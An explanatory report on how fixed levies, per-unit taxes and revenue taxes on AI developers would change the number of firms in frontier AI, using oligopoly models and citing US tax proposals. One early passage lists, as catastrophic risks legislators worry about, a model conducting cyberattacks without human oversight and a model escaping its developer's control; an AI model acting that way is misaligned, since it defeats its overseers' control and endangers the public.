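# Fixed-cost and per-unit taxes on AI risk, and how they affect market entry

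## What are fixed and per-unit taxes on AI risk?

A tax on AI risk is a charge that a government places on AI developers because their systems may harm people who neither build nor buy them. A fixed tax is a set sum that each developer owes however much it sells. A per-unit tax grows with each unit of something countable, such as an hour of chip time, a kilowatt-hour of electricity, or a token, the small piece of text or data in which companies measure and often bill the use of a model. American lawmakers proposed many kinds of AI taxes in 2026 and enacted a few, mostly for reasons other than risk. Fixed and per-unit taxes both raise a developer's costs, whatever their purpose, and a developer that cannot cover its costs leaves the market or never enters it.

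### Corrective taxes and the harms they might price

The economic argument goes back to Arthur Pigou, who pointed out in 1920 that some costs of an activity fall on outsiders. A factory owner who pays for coal but not for the damage its smoke does to the neighbours will produce more than one who pays for both. Economists call the unpaid cost an externality. A corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax, makes the owner pay it. In the textbook case, the rate equals the harm from one more unit of output. If each extra unit does $10 of damage, the tax is $10 per unit. The owner may still produce any amount, but now has reason to produce only units worth more than their full cost, including the smoke damage.

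*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes three ways a company can respond to a tax on electricity. A developer might design models that answer in fewer tokens, switch to more efficient algorithms, or raise its prices. Even raising prices partly serves the tax's purpose, because customers buy less of a service when it costs more.

Several AI harms fit the pattern. One is misuse. Capable models have lowered the skill and money an attacker needs for a cyberattack, and victims bear the losses and pay for insurance and for securing their systems afterwards. Another is accidents, which could be as serious as a developer losing control of its own system. New York's RAISE Act, a 2025 law on frontier AI (the most heavily trained general-purpose models), illustrates the scale of harm that concerns legislators. Its amended text defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single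 incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people, or causes more than a billion dollars of property damage (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The incident might be expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that a model carries out without human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

A third kind of risk comes from training itself. A dangerous model can cause harm before anyone buys access to it, because thieves could steal it or the developer's own staff could use it carelessly. Faivre and Cen would place the tax near the user when harm grows with use, and on the production side when harm comes from training a large model at all.

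The rate is harder to set for AI risk than for smoke, which can be metered, because the probability and cost of an AI catastrophe are, in Faivre and Cen's words, "inherently speculative". Any actual tax would have to be based on a measurable proxy. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), a paper about wasteful energy use, lists the obvious candidates: a data centre's electricity use, its carbon emissions, or the number of FLOPs (single arithmetic operations) a company uses. None of these measures danger, though FLOPs probably come closest to tracking what a model can do.

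### What a developer pays for

Suppose a developer trains one model and then serves users with it. Training costs 350, in arbitrary units of money, and each unit of service costs 40 to supply. The 350 is a fixed cost (F) because it is the same whether the developer sells nothing or a hundred units. The 40 is the marginal cost (c), the cost of supplying one more unit. For an AI company, it consists largely of the chips and power used for inference, which is running a trained model to answer users. The average cost per unit is 75 if the developer sells 10 units and 50 if it sells 35. Size matters so much in this industry, even before any tax, because a larger developer spreads the cost of training over more units.

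A sunk cost is one that the developer cannot recover by leaving the market, while an avoidable cost stops when it leaves. A fixed cost can be either. The training run is fixed and, once finished, mostly sunk (another company might pay something for the model). The security team's salaries are also roughly fixed, but they are avoidable because they end when the company closes. A developer that has not started training has sunk nothing, so it will enter only if it expects to earn back the whole 350. Once it has trained its model, it will stay as long as its sales cover the costs it could still avoid, even if it never recovers the 350. The next training run is avoidable until it begins, so the developer's decision changes again when the model goes out of date.

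The two basic taxes add to different parts of this bill. A fixed levy (L) is a charge that does not depend on how much a developer sells or computes, so it adds to the 350. A per-unit tax (t) is a set amount charged on each unit of some quantity. If that quantity is units of service, the tax adds to the 40.

A developer that sells 10 units pays 100 under either a fixed levy of 100 or a tax of 10 per unit. A developer that sells 50 units pays 500 under the per-unit tax but 100 under the levy, or 2 per unit. One that sells 5 units pays 50 under the per-unit tax and 100 under the levy, or 20 per unit. A newcomer that has trained a model but has no customers yet owes the full levy and no per-unit tax.

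A developer can stop paying a yearly levy by leaving the market, but a one-time entry levy is sunk once paid. An entry levy can therefore keep newcomers out without giving developers already in the market a reason to leave.

A revenue tax, or ad valorem tax, takes a percentage of the value of sales. As with a per-unit tax, a developer with no sales owes nothing. But a per-unit tax takes a larger share of revenue as prices fall, while a revenue tax takes the same share at any price. For example, a tax of 50 cents per million tokens is 10% of the price if the tokens sell for $5 and 50% if they sell for $1. The price of AI services has been falling quickly, so a per-unit rate that looks mild when enacted could become heavy within a few years unless legislators revise it.

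A tax's name can be misleading. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a "token tax" that is really a revenue tax, because it is a percentage markup on the provider's bill. A 10% rate on a dollar of tokens yields ten cents. There is a practical reason to tax revenue instead of the number of tokens. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) points out that tokens are not a standard unit: each company defines its own, the same prompt can produce different counts on different models, and a company can change how it counts. A tax on the token count would therefore depend on a number that the taxpayer controls.

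### What sets off the charge

AI taxes also differ in the event that makes a developer liable. There are six main possibilities, and real proposals often mix them.

The simplest trigger for a tax is being a developer. The purest version would be a licence fee, the same for everyone who trains models. New York comes closest to this. Under the New York State Senate's text, from January 1, 2027, large frontier developers must pay the running costs of the office that oversees them, and they can't develop or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have paid. The legislators wrote that developers would pay "in pro rata shares" but gave no formula. The charge would be a fixed levy on each developer if the costs were split equally, but much more like a revenue tax if they were split by revenue.

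New York's charge is also a threshold levy, meaning that a company owes it only above a set size. It applies only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that took in more than $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a far larger threshold levy. According to The Trusted Professional's *Sanders Proposes AI Equity Tax to Fund Payments for Americans*, companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI would make a one-time transfer of equity equal to half of their outstanding ownership. The value of that equity would vary with the value of the company, but the full obligation would apply as soon as a company crossed the threshold, and a company just below it would owe nothing.

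The third trigger is the start of a training run. A flat charge per run, whatever its size, is mainly theoretical. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on things ranging from data centre water to robotaxis, but no charge per training run. The closest proposal is a permit scheme in the World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026). A regulator would decide which runs are high-stakes, cap the total computing available for them, and require developers to obtain permits, with a multiplier for runs that independent evaluators judge riskier. This is one of the few plans that tie the charge directly to risk. But the permits are issued in units of computing, so a larger run needs more of them and the cost is not flat.

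The fourth trigger is computing. A tax per FLOP or per chip-hour is still only a proposal, but Virginia has a close substitute. Techstrong IT reports that the state's tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centre electricity took effect on July 1, 2026. Representative Andrea Salinas has introduced a federal version of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour for data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. The developer in the example above would bear such a tax on both its training run and serving users, but only the second part would grow with its sales.

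The fifth is the sale of tokens. Digital Today reported that in May 2026 the investor Mark Cuban suggested that commercial providers pay a tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens. His proposal would exempt open-source models and models running on people's own devices. This would be a true per-unit tax, and it is one of the clearest examples in the AI debate.

The last trigger is revenue. Senator Ron Wyden's staff proposed a gross receipts tax on the operators of American data centres, at what the Senate Finance Committee (2026) calls "a low single-digit rate". Representative Greg Casar's bill uses both this trigger and the previous one. It would tax the value of the tokens a company sells or its revenue from AI products, whichever is higher (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026).

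### Taxes with other aims

Hardly any of these charges were first proposed as a way to price danger. Casar's rate would rise with unemployment, and the money would pay for public jobs. Wyden wants to support displaced workers and affected communities, and Sanders wants to spread the wealth from AI. Gordon and Patel observe in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that many people who want to tax AI simply want to raise money for workers who lose their jobs to it. Academics often worry about government revenue. About three quarters of US federal revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood (2026), *The future of tax policy*, and that revenue shrinks if machines do more of the work.

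A tax's aim affects its design. Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxes on computing because these would discourage investment in AI, much as taxing steel would have done during the industrial revolution. Someone who fears what the next training run might produce would want that discouragement. Korinek and Lockwood, like Irwin and colleagues, would also exempt sales from one business to another. That exemption makes sense for a consumption tax but much less sense for a corrective one, because a model that helps an attacker does the same damage whether the account belongs to a person or a firm. The right rate differs too, since a corrective tax should match the harm, however large. If the tax reduces the harmful activity, it also raises less revenue, a conflict that Gordon and Patel see in AI taxes generally.

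None of this changes what a given tax does to a developer's accounts. A charge of 10 on each unit of service turns a marginal cost of 40 into 50 whether the legislature was thinking of bioweapons or of unemployed paralegals. So the jobs and revenue proposals are usable evidence about entry, provided that one looks at the base, the rate and the exemptions and ignores the title of the bill. (How the government spends the money could matter, if it handed some of it back to developers.)

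### Why the number of developers is at issue

The usual supply-and-demand diagram of a corrective tax shows total quantity falling, but not who the suppliers are. That omission does little harm in a market with thousands of small producers, but it matters in frontier AI, where a few producers each face very large costs before their first sale. Total output could fall by a tenth because ten developers each sold a little less, or because one of the ten closed and the others sold as much as before.

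The first outcome leaves ten frontier models that someone could steal or lose control of. The second leaves nine, and customers have one fewer company to choose from. Total use may be the right thing to track if the danger comes from using the models, but if it comes from training them, the number of developers matters regardless of total use.

Writers on AI taxation mention market entry but do not analyze it in detail. Faivre and Cen note that scarce computing, energy, data and talent already keep smaller rivals out of frontier development, and they warn that lobbying could shape a tax to protect incumbents. They also argue that taxes burden small firms less than regulation does, since every firm already files tax returns. They may well be right about the paperwork, but a fixed levy can still fall harder on a small firm, as it does on the developer paying 20 a unit. Irwin and colleagues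 compare seven taxes by whether they track usage, how easily an auditor could check them and how much they endanger innovation, but not by how many companies would remain in the market. Answering that question requires drawing on the general economics of markets with large fixed costs and on industries that have faced such charges for longer.

Economists usually start from free entry, the condition that firms enter a market until one more would make a loss. The number of firms (N) then depends on how much customers will pay, what it costs to train and serve models, and what the government adds to either cost. Comparing a fixed levy with a per-unit tax means working out how many developers can cover their costs at once under each, and how much each developer has to sell to break even.

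## How does each tax change the scale a developer needs and the number of firms?

A fixed levy raises the amount that each developer must sell to cover its costs. A per-unit tax shrinks the market that developers share, so the market can support fewer of them. Either tax can reduce the number of developers, but in a market with several, a government can collect much more from a per-unit tax than from a fixed levy before a developer has to close.

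These conclusions come from general economic theory, and nobody has tested them on AI companies. The theory assumes that all developers are identical and sell the same product, which is a large simplification but allows exact answers.

### The scale a developer needs

"Scale" can mean two things here. Minimum efficient scale is the smallest output at which a firm's average cost is at or near its lowest, so it depends only on costs. Break-even scale is the output at which a firm just covers all its costs at the market price, so it also depends on that price.

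Efficient scale is easiest to work out when each extra unit costs slightly more to supply than the one before. A growing developer might have to rent older chips, for example, or buy power at worse rates. Suppose that the total cost of supplying q units is

F + cq + dq²/2

where d measures how fast the marginal cost rises. Dividing by q gives the average cost, F/q + c + dq/2. As output grows, the first term falls and the last term rises. Average cost is lowest where those two terms are equal, at q = √(2F/d).

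A fixed levy L adds to the fixed cost F, so the efficient scale rises to √(2(F + L)/d). Because of the square root, a levy that doubles the fixed cost raises the efficient scale by only 41%. A per-unit tax t raises average cost by the same amount at every output, so average cost is still lowest at the same output.

Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, give an example with a fixed cost of 5. The efficient scale is 0.71 units when marginal cost rises steeply and 1.58 when it rises more gently. Adding a fixed tax of 5 would raise the efficient scale in the gentler case from 1.58 to 2.24, while a per-unit tax of any size would leave it at 1.58. When marginal cost doesn't rise at all, they list the efficient scale as infinite.

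That last case applies to the developer introduced earlier, which pays 350 to train its model and 40 for each unit it supplies. Its average cost, 40 + 350/q, keeps falling toward 40 as output q rises, so no output minimizes it. A practical substitute is the output at which average cost exceeds marginal cost by a share x, which is F/(xc). If x is 10%, the developer needs to sell 87.5 units, at an average cost of 44.

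By this measure, a levy of 50 raises the efficient scale from 87.5 to 100. A per-unit tax of 10 lowers it to 70, because average cost now has to come within 10% of 50 instead of 40. The tax makes training a smaller share of a larger total cost, but it doesn't make the developer any better at working on a small scale, so the lower figure doesn't mean that entry is easier.

Break-even scale is a better guide to entry. A developer earns a margin of P − c − t on each unit, where P is the price, and it breaks even when its sales are

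q = (F + L)/(P − c − t).

At a price of 60 with no tax, the margin is 20 and the developer has to sell 17.5 units to break even. A fixed levy of 50 raises that to 20 units. If the price stayed at 60, a per-unit tax of 5 would cut the margin to 15 and raise the break-even scale to 23.3 units.

But every rival pays the tax too, so all the developers have a reason to sell less, and the price rises above 60. With five developers in the market described below, the price would rise to about 64.2, and the break-even scale would be about 18.3 units instead of 23.3. The effect of a per-unit tax on a developer therefore cannot be worked out from that developer's accounts alone.

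Bresnahan and Reiss measure break-even scale in customers instead of units. To break even, a firm needs enough customers to equal its fixed cost divided by the profit it makes on each customer before fixed costs. Their "entry threshold" is the market size at which a given number of firms can just break even. A levy raises the threshold by increasing the fixed cost, and a per-unit tax raises it by reducing the profit on each customer.

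### How many developers fit

Suppose that the price of AI services is 160 minus the total amount that all developers sell. Each developer has the costs above and decides how much to sell, taking its rivals' quantities as given. For an AI company, that quantity might be the computing capacity it sets aside to serve users. Economists call this Cournot competition, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who described it in 1838. (Other kinds of competition can support more or fewer firms.)

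To derive the number of developers in a form that is easier to reuse, let the price be a − bQ, where Q is total output. In the example, a is 160 and b is 1.

A developer that sells one more unit earns the margin P − c − t on it. But the extra unit also pushes the price down by b on all the q units the developer sells. It therefore expands until the gain equals the loss:

P − c − t = bq.

With N identical developers, total output is Nq and the price is a − bNq. Putting that price into the equation and solving for q gives the output of each developer:

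q = (a − c − t)/(b(N + 1)).

Each developer's operating profit, meaning its profit before fixed costs, is its margin times its output. Since the margin is bq, that comes to bq². Under free entry, firms keep arriving until operating profit only just covers the fixed cost and the levy, so bq² = F + L. Each developer's output is then

q = √((F + L)/b).

Setting the two expressions for q equal to each other gives the number of developers:

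N + 1 = (a − c − t)/√(b(F + L)).

Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, give the same formula without the taxes and use it to ask whether free entry brings in more firms than is socially optimal.

The levy raises the output at which a developer breaks even. The per-unit tax does not change that output once the number of developers has adjusted, but it lowers a − c − t, the gap between the most any customer would pay and the cost of supplying a unit, including the tax. Total output therefore falls, and because each developer still produces the same amount, the market supports fewer developers.

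In the example market without taxes, the formula gives N = 5.41, so the market holds five developers. *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria* (Polo, 2016) states that when the number of firms must be whole, every firm in the market must cover its fixed cost, and one more firm would make all of them fall short. Five developers sell 20 units each at a price of 60, and each earns an operating profit of 400, which covers the fixed cost of 350. Six would sell about 17 units each and earn only 294, which would not cover it.

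Five developers earn 400 each before fixed costs of 350, so all five can stay if the levy is no more than 50. Four would earn 576 each, so they can stay with a levy of up to 226. Under a per-unit tax of t, five developers earn (120 − t)²/36 each before fixed costs, which covers the 350 as long as t is no more than about 7.75.

| Developers | Operating profit of each, untaxed | Highest levy | Revenue from that levy | Highest per-unit tax | Revenue from that tax |
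|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 50 | 250 | 7.75 | 725 |
| 4 | 576 | 226 | 904 | 26.46 | 1,980 |
| 3 | 900 | 550 | 1,650 | 45.17 | 2,535 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 1,250 | 2,500 | 63.88 | 2,390 |
| 1 | 3,600 | 3,250 | 3,250 | 82.58 | 1,545 |

Two taxes that leave the same number of developers can have very different effects on use and price. A levy of 226 and a per-unit tax of 26.46 each reduce the number of developers from five to four, but the levy cuts use by only 4%, while the per-unit tax cuts it by a quarter. Under the levy, the four developers sell 24 units each, or 96 in all, at a price of 64. Under the per-unit tax, they sell 18.7 units each, or 75 in all, at a price of about 85.

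The levy has so little effect on use because developers mostly take customers from one another, which Mankiw and Whinston call business stealing. When a fifth developer joins four others, it sells 20 units, but total sales rise only from 96 to 100, so its rivals would have made the other 16 sales. If a levy drives the fifth developer away, the remaining four win back most of its business.

### Comparing taxes that raise the same revenue

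A levy can raise at most 250 without losing a developer, or 50 from each of the five. The per-unit tax can raise about 725. To raise 725 from a levy, the government would have to charge each of the five developers 145, which they couldn't all pay. One would leave, and the other four would owe about 181 each.

The extra revenue from the per-unit tax comes mostly from customers. A levy doesn't change the cost of supplying one more unit, so no developer has a reason to change its output. While all five stay, the price remains at 60 and the developers bear the whole levy. A per-unit tax of 7.75 makes all of them cut output, and the price rises to 66.46. Each developer pays 145 in tax. It recovers about 121 through the higher price and loses about 26 on units it no longer sells, so its profit falls by 50.

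With N developers, a small per-unit tax t lowers each developer's output q by t/(b(N + 1)). Operating profit is bq², so it falls by 2qt/(N + 1). The developer's tax bill is tq, so profit falls by 2/(N + 1) of the bill, or about a third when there are five developers. A levy lowers profit by its full amount.

The same difference applies to the number of developers, N. The calculation is simpler if N can be a fraction, which Goerke (2016) calls a usual assumption in *Tax Evasion in a Cournot Oligopoly with Endogenous Entry*. Suppose the government wants to collect a small sum R.

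With a levy, it charges each developer R/N. By the formula for N, a small levy L reduces the number of developers by (N + 1)L/(2F). The loss is therefore

(N + 1)R/(2NF).

With a per-unit tax, it charges R/(Nq) on each unit. A small tax t reduces the number of developers by t/√(bF), and each developer sells √(F/b) units. The loss works out at

R/(NF).

Dividing the first loss by the second shows that a levy removes (N + 1)/2 times as many developers as a per-unit tax that raises the same small revenue. This ratio is 5.5 in a market with ten developers, 3 with five and 2 with three. With one developer, it is 1, so the two taxes have the same effect.

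The gap closes because a single developer has no rivals whose output the tax could reduce. It already charges the price that maximizes its profit, so raising the price slightly gains it nothing, and it bears all of a small tax. Five competing developers each sell more than would be best for them as a group. A tax that makes them all sell less moves the price toward the monopoly price, which recovers part of what they pay in tax.

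The ratio holds only for small taxes. A large per-unit tax cuts sales so much that far less is left to tax. At the highest per-unit tax that keeps two developers in the market, the government collects 2,390, while a levy could collect 2,500 from the same two. With one developer left, the levy raises more than twice as much as the per-unit tax. A government that wants a lot of revenue from a nearly monopolized market would lose fewer developers by using a levy.

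A tax on profits can act like a levy if developers cannot deduct the cost of entering. Goerke analyzes such a tax, charged as a percentage of operating profit. In the example, each developer would pay tax on its operating profit of 400, with no deduction for the 350 spent on training. Five developers could stay in the market at a rate of up to 12.5%, which would raise 250, the same as the levy. Like the levy, the tax gives developers no reason to change their output, so customers pay none of it unless a developer leaves.

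Goerke notes that economists have not looked closely at taxes as a way to deter entry. The algebra above is standard, but little published work exists to check it against, even outside AI.

### Why the effect comes in jumps

The number of developers must be a whole number, so a tax may have no effect on entry until it crosses a critical level. In the example, a levy of 50 changes neither the number of developers nor the price, but a levy of 51 forces one of the five out of the market.

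The jump can leave the remaining developers better off than before the tax. Each of the five earned 400 and paid 350 for training, which left 50. After a levy of 51 removes one of them, the other four each earn 576, pay 401 for training and the levy, and keep 175. A per-unit tax of 8 also removes one developer and leaves each of the others with about 152. A developer that expects to survive may therefore welcome either tax. Because the developers in the example are identical, the theory doesn't determine which one would leave.

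Corchón and Fradera prove in *Comparative statics in Cournot free entry equilibrium* that, when the number of firms must be a whole number, a higher fixed cost never increases the number of firms or total output, and never reduces the output of each firm. It may leave all three unchanged. The result doesn't require linear demand, so the direction of a levy's effect is fairly secure.

They find that the effect of a change in marginal cost on the number of firms is harder to predict because it depends on the shape of demand. They reach a definite answer only under an extra condition, which they describe as very restrictive. The example market meets that condition, so a per-unit tax can only reduce the number of developers there. That conclusion might not hold in a market with a different demand curve.

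Corchón and Fradera also calculate how much profit a firm can make under free entry before another firm enters. With straight-line demand and N firms, profit after fixed costs must be less than (2N + 3)/(N + 1)² of the fixed cost, which is also the most a levy could take without driving a firm out. The limit is 78% of the fixed cost with two firms, 36% with five and just under 10% with twenty.

These are upper limits, and a market may be anywhere below them. The five developers in the example could absorb a levy of at most 14% of their fixed cost. If training cost 399 instead of 350, the market would still hold five developers, but a levy of 2 would remove one. To tell whether a proposed levy would close a developer, a legislator needs to know the developers' profits as well as their number.

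Economists who study pollution have found similar jumps. *Environmental Policy When Market Structure and Plant Locations are Endogenous* (1993) analyzes two firms that choose how many plants to build and in which of two regions. At critical levels of policy, a small change makes a firm open or close a plant, which abruptly shifts the region's pollution and welfare. The usual way to set a corrective tax is to compare the harm and benefit of one more unit of output. Near a critical level, this method can set the tax badly wrong, because a small increase removes far more than one unit.

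Growth in demand also moves these critical levels. Suppose that the number of customers grows while each one's demand stays the same. Without taxes, the example market has to grow by 19% before a sixth developer can break even. A levy of 50 raises that to 36%, and so does a per-unit tax of 7.75. At 226, the levy keeps out even a fifth developer until the market has grown by 44%. In an expanding industry, then, a tax may delay entry instead of preventing it. (Doubling the number of customers doesn't double the number of developers, because competition also lowers the margin. In the example, it raises the number from five to eight.)

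### Developers that have already paid for training

The developers considered so far have not yet spent the 350. A developer that has already trained its model needs to cover only the costs it can still avoid. Dunne, Klimek and colleagues (2009), in *Entry, Exit, and the Determinants of Market Structure*, point out that an existing firm may therefore stay in a market that a newcomer with the same prospects would not enter.

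Suppose that each model earns money for one year and that five developers have just finished training theirs, at a cost of 350 each that they cannot recover. The government then announces an annual levy of 300, which a developer can avoid by closing. Each developer expects to earn 400 before fixed costs, so it will stay, pay the levy and keep 100. That is less than it spent on training, but closing would leave it with nothing.

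Now suppose that only four developers have trained models and a fifth is thinking of joining them. It also expects to earn 400, but it would have to pay 350 for training as well as the levy of 300, so it will stay out. Any annual levy between 50 and 400 deters a new fifth developer without driving out an existing one. If five developers are already operating and the levy rises above 400, one of them closes. The other four then earn 576 each, so they can stay if the levy is no higher than that.

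A per-unit tax is even less likely to drive out a developer that has already trained its model. If it has no other fixed costs, it keeps selling as long as the tax is below 120, because it still makes money on every unit. Yet a tax of 8 is enough to deter a new fifth developer. In practice, developers also have avoidable fixed costs, such as security staff. If those come to 100 a year, and the 350 for training is already spent, each of the five can bear a levy of up to 300 or a per-unit tax of up to 60.

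This protection ends when the model goes out of date and the developer has to decide whether to spend another 350. Under the levy of 300, the market can support only three developers that still have to pay for training. All five would stay for the first year, and two would drop out when the next round of training was due. So the number of developers just after a tax takes effect can be a poor guide to its long-run effect.

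A levy charged only on entry never forces a developer to leave, but in the example any entry levy above 50 would keep out a fifth developer, just as an annual levy would. Baumol and Willig (1981), in *Fixed Costs, Sunk Costs, Entry Barriers, and Sustainability of Monopoly*, argue that only sunk costs are real barriers to entry. By that standard, only the entry levy is in itself a barrier, though both levies reduce the number of developers that can cover their costs in the example.

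Evidence from other markets supports the distinction between entry and exit. Bresnahan and Reiss acknowledge in their 1991 study that a survey of many markets at a single moment can't separate fixed costs from sunk ones. In *Measuring the Importance of Sunk Costs* (1994), they followed rural American dentists over time and found that a market had to shrink well below the size needed to attract a dentist before an existing one would leave. *Does the Fourth Entrant Make Any Difference* studies a younger and more technical industry, local American broadband from 1999 to 2003. Its estimates of the intensity of competition swung unreasonably from year to year when sunk costs were ignored, and the swings disappeared once those costs were included.

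Uncertainty widens the gap between the price that triggers entry and the price that triggers exit. A newcomer that can't predict prices may wait for better ones before sinking money into a model, and an existing developer may keep operating at a loss in case prices recover. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) calculates both trigger prices and finds a substantial gap even when sunk costs are small. A temporary levy could therefore have a lasting effect. If an annual levy of 410 closed one of the five developers and the government then repealed it, a replacement could expect to earn 400 on a training cost of 350. That would justify entry if the 400 were certain, but might not if the price could fall.

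The cost of entry also matters to developers already in the market, because the threat of newcomers limits their long-run profits. Dunne and colleagues studied this effect among American dentists and chiropractors, using records from more than 400 small markets between 1977 and 2002. They calculated that cutting the average cost of entry for dentists by 7% would reduce a monopolist's long-run profits as much as having a competitor would. An entry levy would raise the cost of entry and protect existing developers' profits, so they would have good reason to support one they did not have to pay.

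Even a per-unit tax can protect an existing firm in this way. Schoonbeek and de Vries (2008), in *Environmental Taxes and Industry Monopolization*, model a polluting monopolist and a possible rival that would have to pay a fixed entry cost. In their numerical example, the rival stays out if the tax on each unit of emissions is at least 1.33. The monopolist then earns 4.50, slightly more than the 4.43 it earns when the tax is 0.36 and the rival enters.

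The timing of an entry levy can also affect the number of developers. If a government introduces a levy of 60 when there are already five developers, all five can stay, and they can keep paying for new models as long as retraining doesn't count as entry. If it does so when there are four, a fifth won't enter until the market grows. Two countries with the same demand, costs and tax could therefore have different numbers of developers for years.

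## Does the answer depend on how developers compete?

The effect of a per-unit tax does. In the example market, developers sell identical services, and customers buy less when the price rises. If customers kept buying at any price, developers could pass all of a per-unit tax on to them, and none would have to leave. A fixed levy would still reduce the number of developers, because it gives them no reason to raise their prices.

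The alternative markets below start from the same point as the example market without taxes, with five developers each selling 20 units at a price of 60. Costs are also the same as in the example, so each developer earns 400 before paying its fixed cost of 350.

### When buyers prefer different models

Salop (1979), in *Monopolistic Competition with Outside Goods*, studied competition between firms whose products differ. In the standard version of the model, buyers are spread evenly around a circle one unit long. Each point on the circle represents a kind of product, so one developer's product might be close to what programmers want and another's close to what novelists want. Each buyer buys one unit and bears a cost of k times the distance between their own position and that of the product they choose.

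Suppose there are M buyers and N evenly spaced developers. If one developer charges p while its neighbours charge m, it sells

M(1/N + (m − p)/k).

Raising its price by 1 earns it 1 more on each unit it sells but loses it M/k buyers, each worth p − c − t. When all developers charge the same, each has M/N buyers, and the gain equals the loss at

p = c + t + k/N.

The margin is therefore k/N whatever the tax. Each developer's operating profit is Mk/N², and setting this equal to F + L gives

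N = √(Mk/(F + L)).

With M set to one and no levy, this is the textbook formula √(k/F). The per-unit tax has dropped out.

With 100 buyers and k = 100, the circle holds five developers, as the example market does. A levy above 50 removes one of them, and a levy above 275 removes a second. A per-unit tax of 26 removes none, although a tax just above 7.75 removed one in the example market. On the circle, the tax of 26 raises the price from 60 to 86, and each developer still earns 400 before fixed costs.

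Developers are protected because their rivals pay the same tax, so no buyer gains by switching, and because no buyer gives up AI altogether. The second condition is more doubtful. In *Efficiency and Incidence of Taxation with Free Entry and Love-of-Variety Preferences*, Kroft, Laliberté and colleagues (2021) also find that a tax causes no entry or exit if total demand doesn't respond to price at all. Their model is more general and covers both price and quantity competition.

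The result can fail if buyers can choose not to buy. Suppose no buyer will accept a combined price and mismatch cost above 70. With five developers, the worst-served buyers are a tenth of the circle from the nearest one, so their mismatch cost is 10 and a price of 60 puts them at their limit. Developers would lose more by driving these buyers away than by absorbing a small tax, so they keep the price at 60.

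Once the tax passes 2.5, one developer leaves. The other four then have to attract buyers who are further away, so they cut the price, including tax, to 57.5. If the tax is above about 3.5, no developer can break even. Salop found that cost changes can have perverse effects of this kind when the market is at such a limit.

Here the government can collect at most 250 from a per-unit tax without losing a developer, the same as from a levy. A per-unit tax burdens developers less than a levy only to the extent that they can raise their prices.

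Some developers can also tailor a model to each customer and negotiate each price separately. Metcalf and Norman (2002), in *Oligopoly Deregulation and the Taxation of Commodities*, analyze this case on Salop's circle. The best-placed firm charges a customer the lowest price at which the next-best firm could cover its costs, including tax. Its margin equals its advantage in tailoring the product, which neither a per-unit tax nor a revenue tax changes. Metcalf and Norman conclude that governments cannot use such taxes to change the number of firms in internet markets of this kind. But their formula for the number of firms includes the fixed cost, so a levy that raised this cost would reduce the number of firms.

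They also consider the case where firms cannot afford to reposition their products, so a newcomer has to squeeze in between two existing firms. If firms set a separate price for each customer, the newcomer can expect only a quarter of the operating profit that each existing firm earned before it arrived. Existing firms can therefore earn up to four times the fixed cost without attracting a rival. With a fixed cost of 350, a firm earning the maximum of 1,400 could pay a levy of up to 1,050 and stay in business.

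### When buyers have a fixed budget

Customers might instead set aside a fixed sum for AI and spread it over several models. Their total budget is E, and σ measures how readily they substitute one model for another. If one developer alone raises its price by 1%, it loses about σ% of its sales.

Each developer then adds a fixed percentage to its marginal cost, and its price is

p = (c + t)σ/(σ − 1).

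Its margin is always 1/σ of the price, so the developers together earn E/σ before fixed costs. Dividing that by what each one has to cover gives

N = E/(σ(F + L)).

The per-unit tax drops out again. A budget of 6,000 and a σ of 3 reproduce the usual five developers. A per-unit tax of 7.75 raises the price from 60 to about 71.6, which is more than the tax itself, because developers apply their percentage markup to the tax as well. Use falls from 100 units to 84. Each developer sells less but earns more on each unit, and its operating profit stays at 400. A levy above 50 removes one developer, and a levy above 150 removes a second. (The pricing formula assumes that each firm is too small to affect the general price level, which is a stretch with only five firms.)

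The result depends on customers' total budget staying the same. If higher prices lead customers to spend less in total, a per-unit tax reduces the number of developers. If they spend more, the tax can allow new ones to enter. Suppose the price rises by 19% but customers cut their use by only 12%. Their total spending then rises by about 5%, to 6,300, which is just enough to support a sixth developer.

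In *Tax Incidence in Differentiated Product Oligopoly*, Anderson, de Palma and Kreider find that the same can happen when firms set prices and sell different products. Under some demand conditions, a tax increase raises profits in the short run and therefore the number of firms in the long run.

### Where revenue taxes fit

A revenue tax takes a share of all of a developer's revenue, including the part that would have paid for training. In the market with a fixed budget, a tax at rate r leaves each developer with a fraction 1 − r of its former operating profit, so the value the formula gives for N shrinks by the same factor. Metcalf and Norman show that a revenue tax also acts like a higher fixed cost on Salop's circle if firms charge all customers the same price. In either market, all five developers can stay if the rate is at most 12.5%.

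The limit in the example market is lower, at about 7.5%, because customers there also cut back their use. The table shows the highest charge of each kind that five developers can bear, with the revenue it raises in brackets.

| Market | Levy | Revenue tax | Per-unit tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical services (the example market) | 50 (250) | 7.5% (460) | 7.75 (725) |
| Every buyer buys one unit | 50 (250) | 12.5% (821) | No limit |
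| Fixed total budget | 50 (250) | 12.5% (750) | No limit |

In all three markets, the revenue tax can raise more than the levy before a developer leaves. The per-unit tax can raise even more, or at least has no limit.

The revenue tax raises the price less than a per-unit tax that collects the same amount. In the example market, a revenue tax of 7.5% collects 460, takes the price to 62.7 and leaves each developer with 350 before fixed costs. A per-unit tax of about 4.8 also collects 460, but it takes the price to 64 and leaves each developer with 369. Under the revenue tax, a developer that sells more and pushes the price down also pays less tax on each unit, so it has less reason to hold back output. Hamilton shows in *Tax incidence under oligopoly* that this holds generally for firms selling identical products. For a given initial charge per unit, total output and welfare are higher when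 the charge falls faster as output grows.

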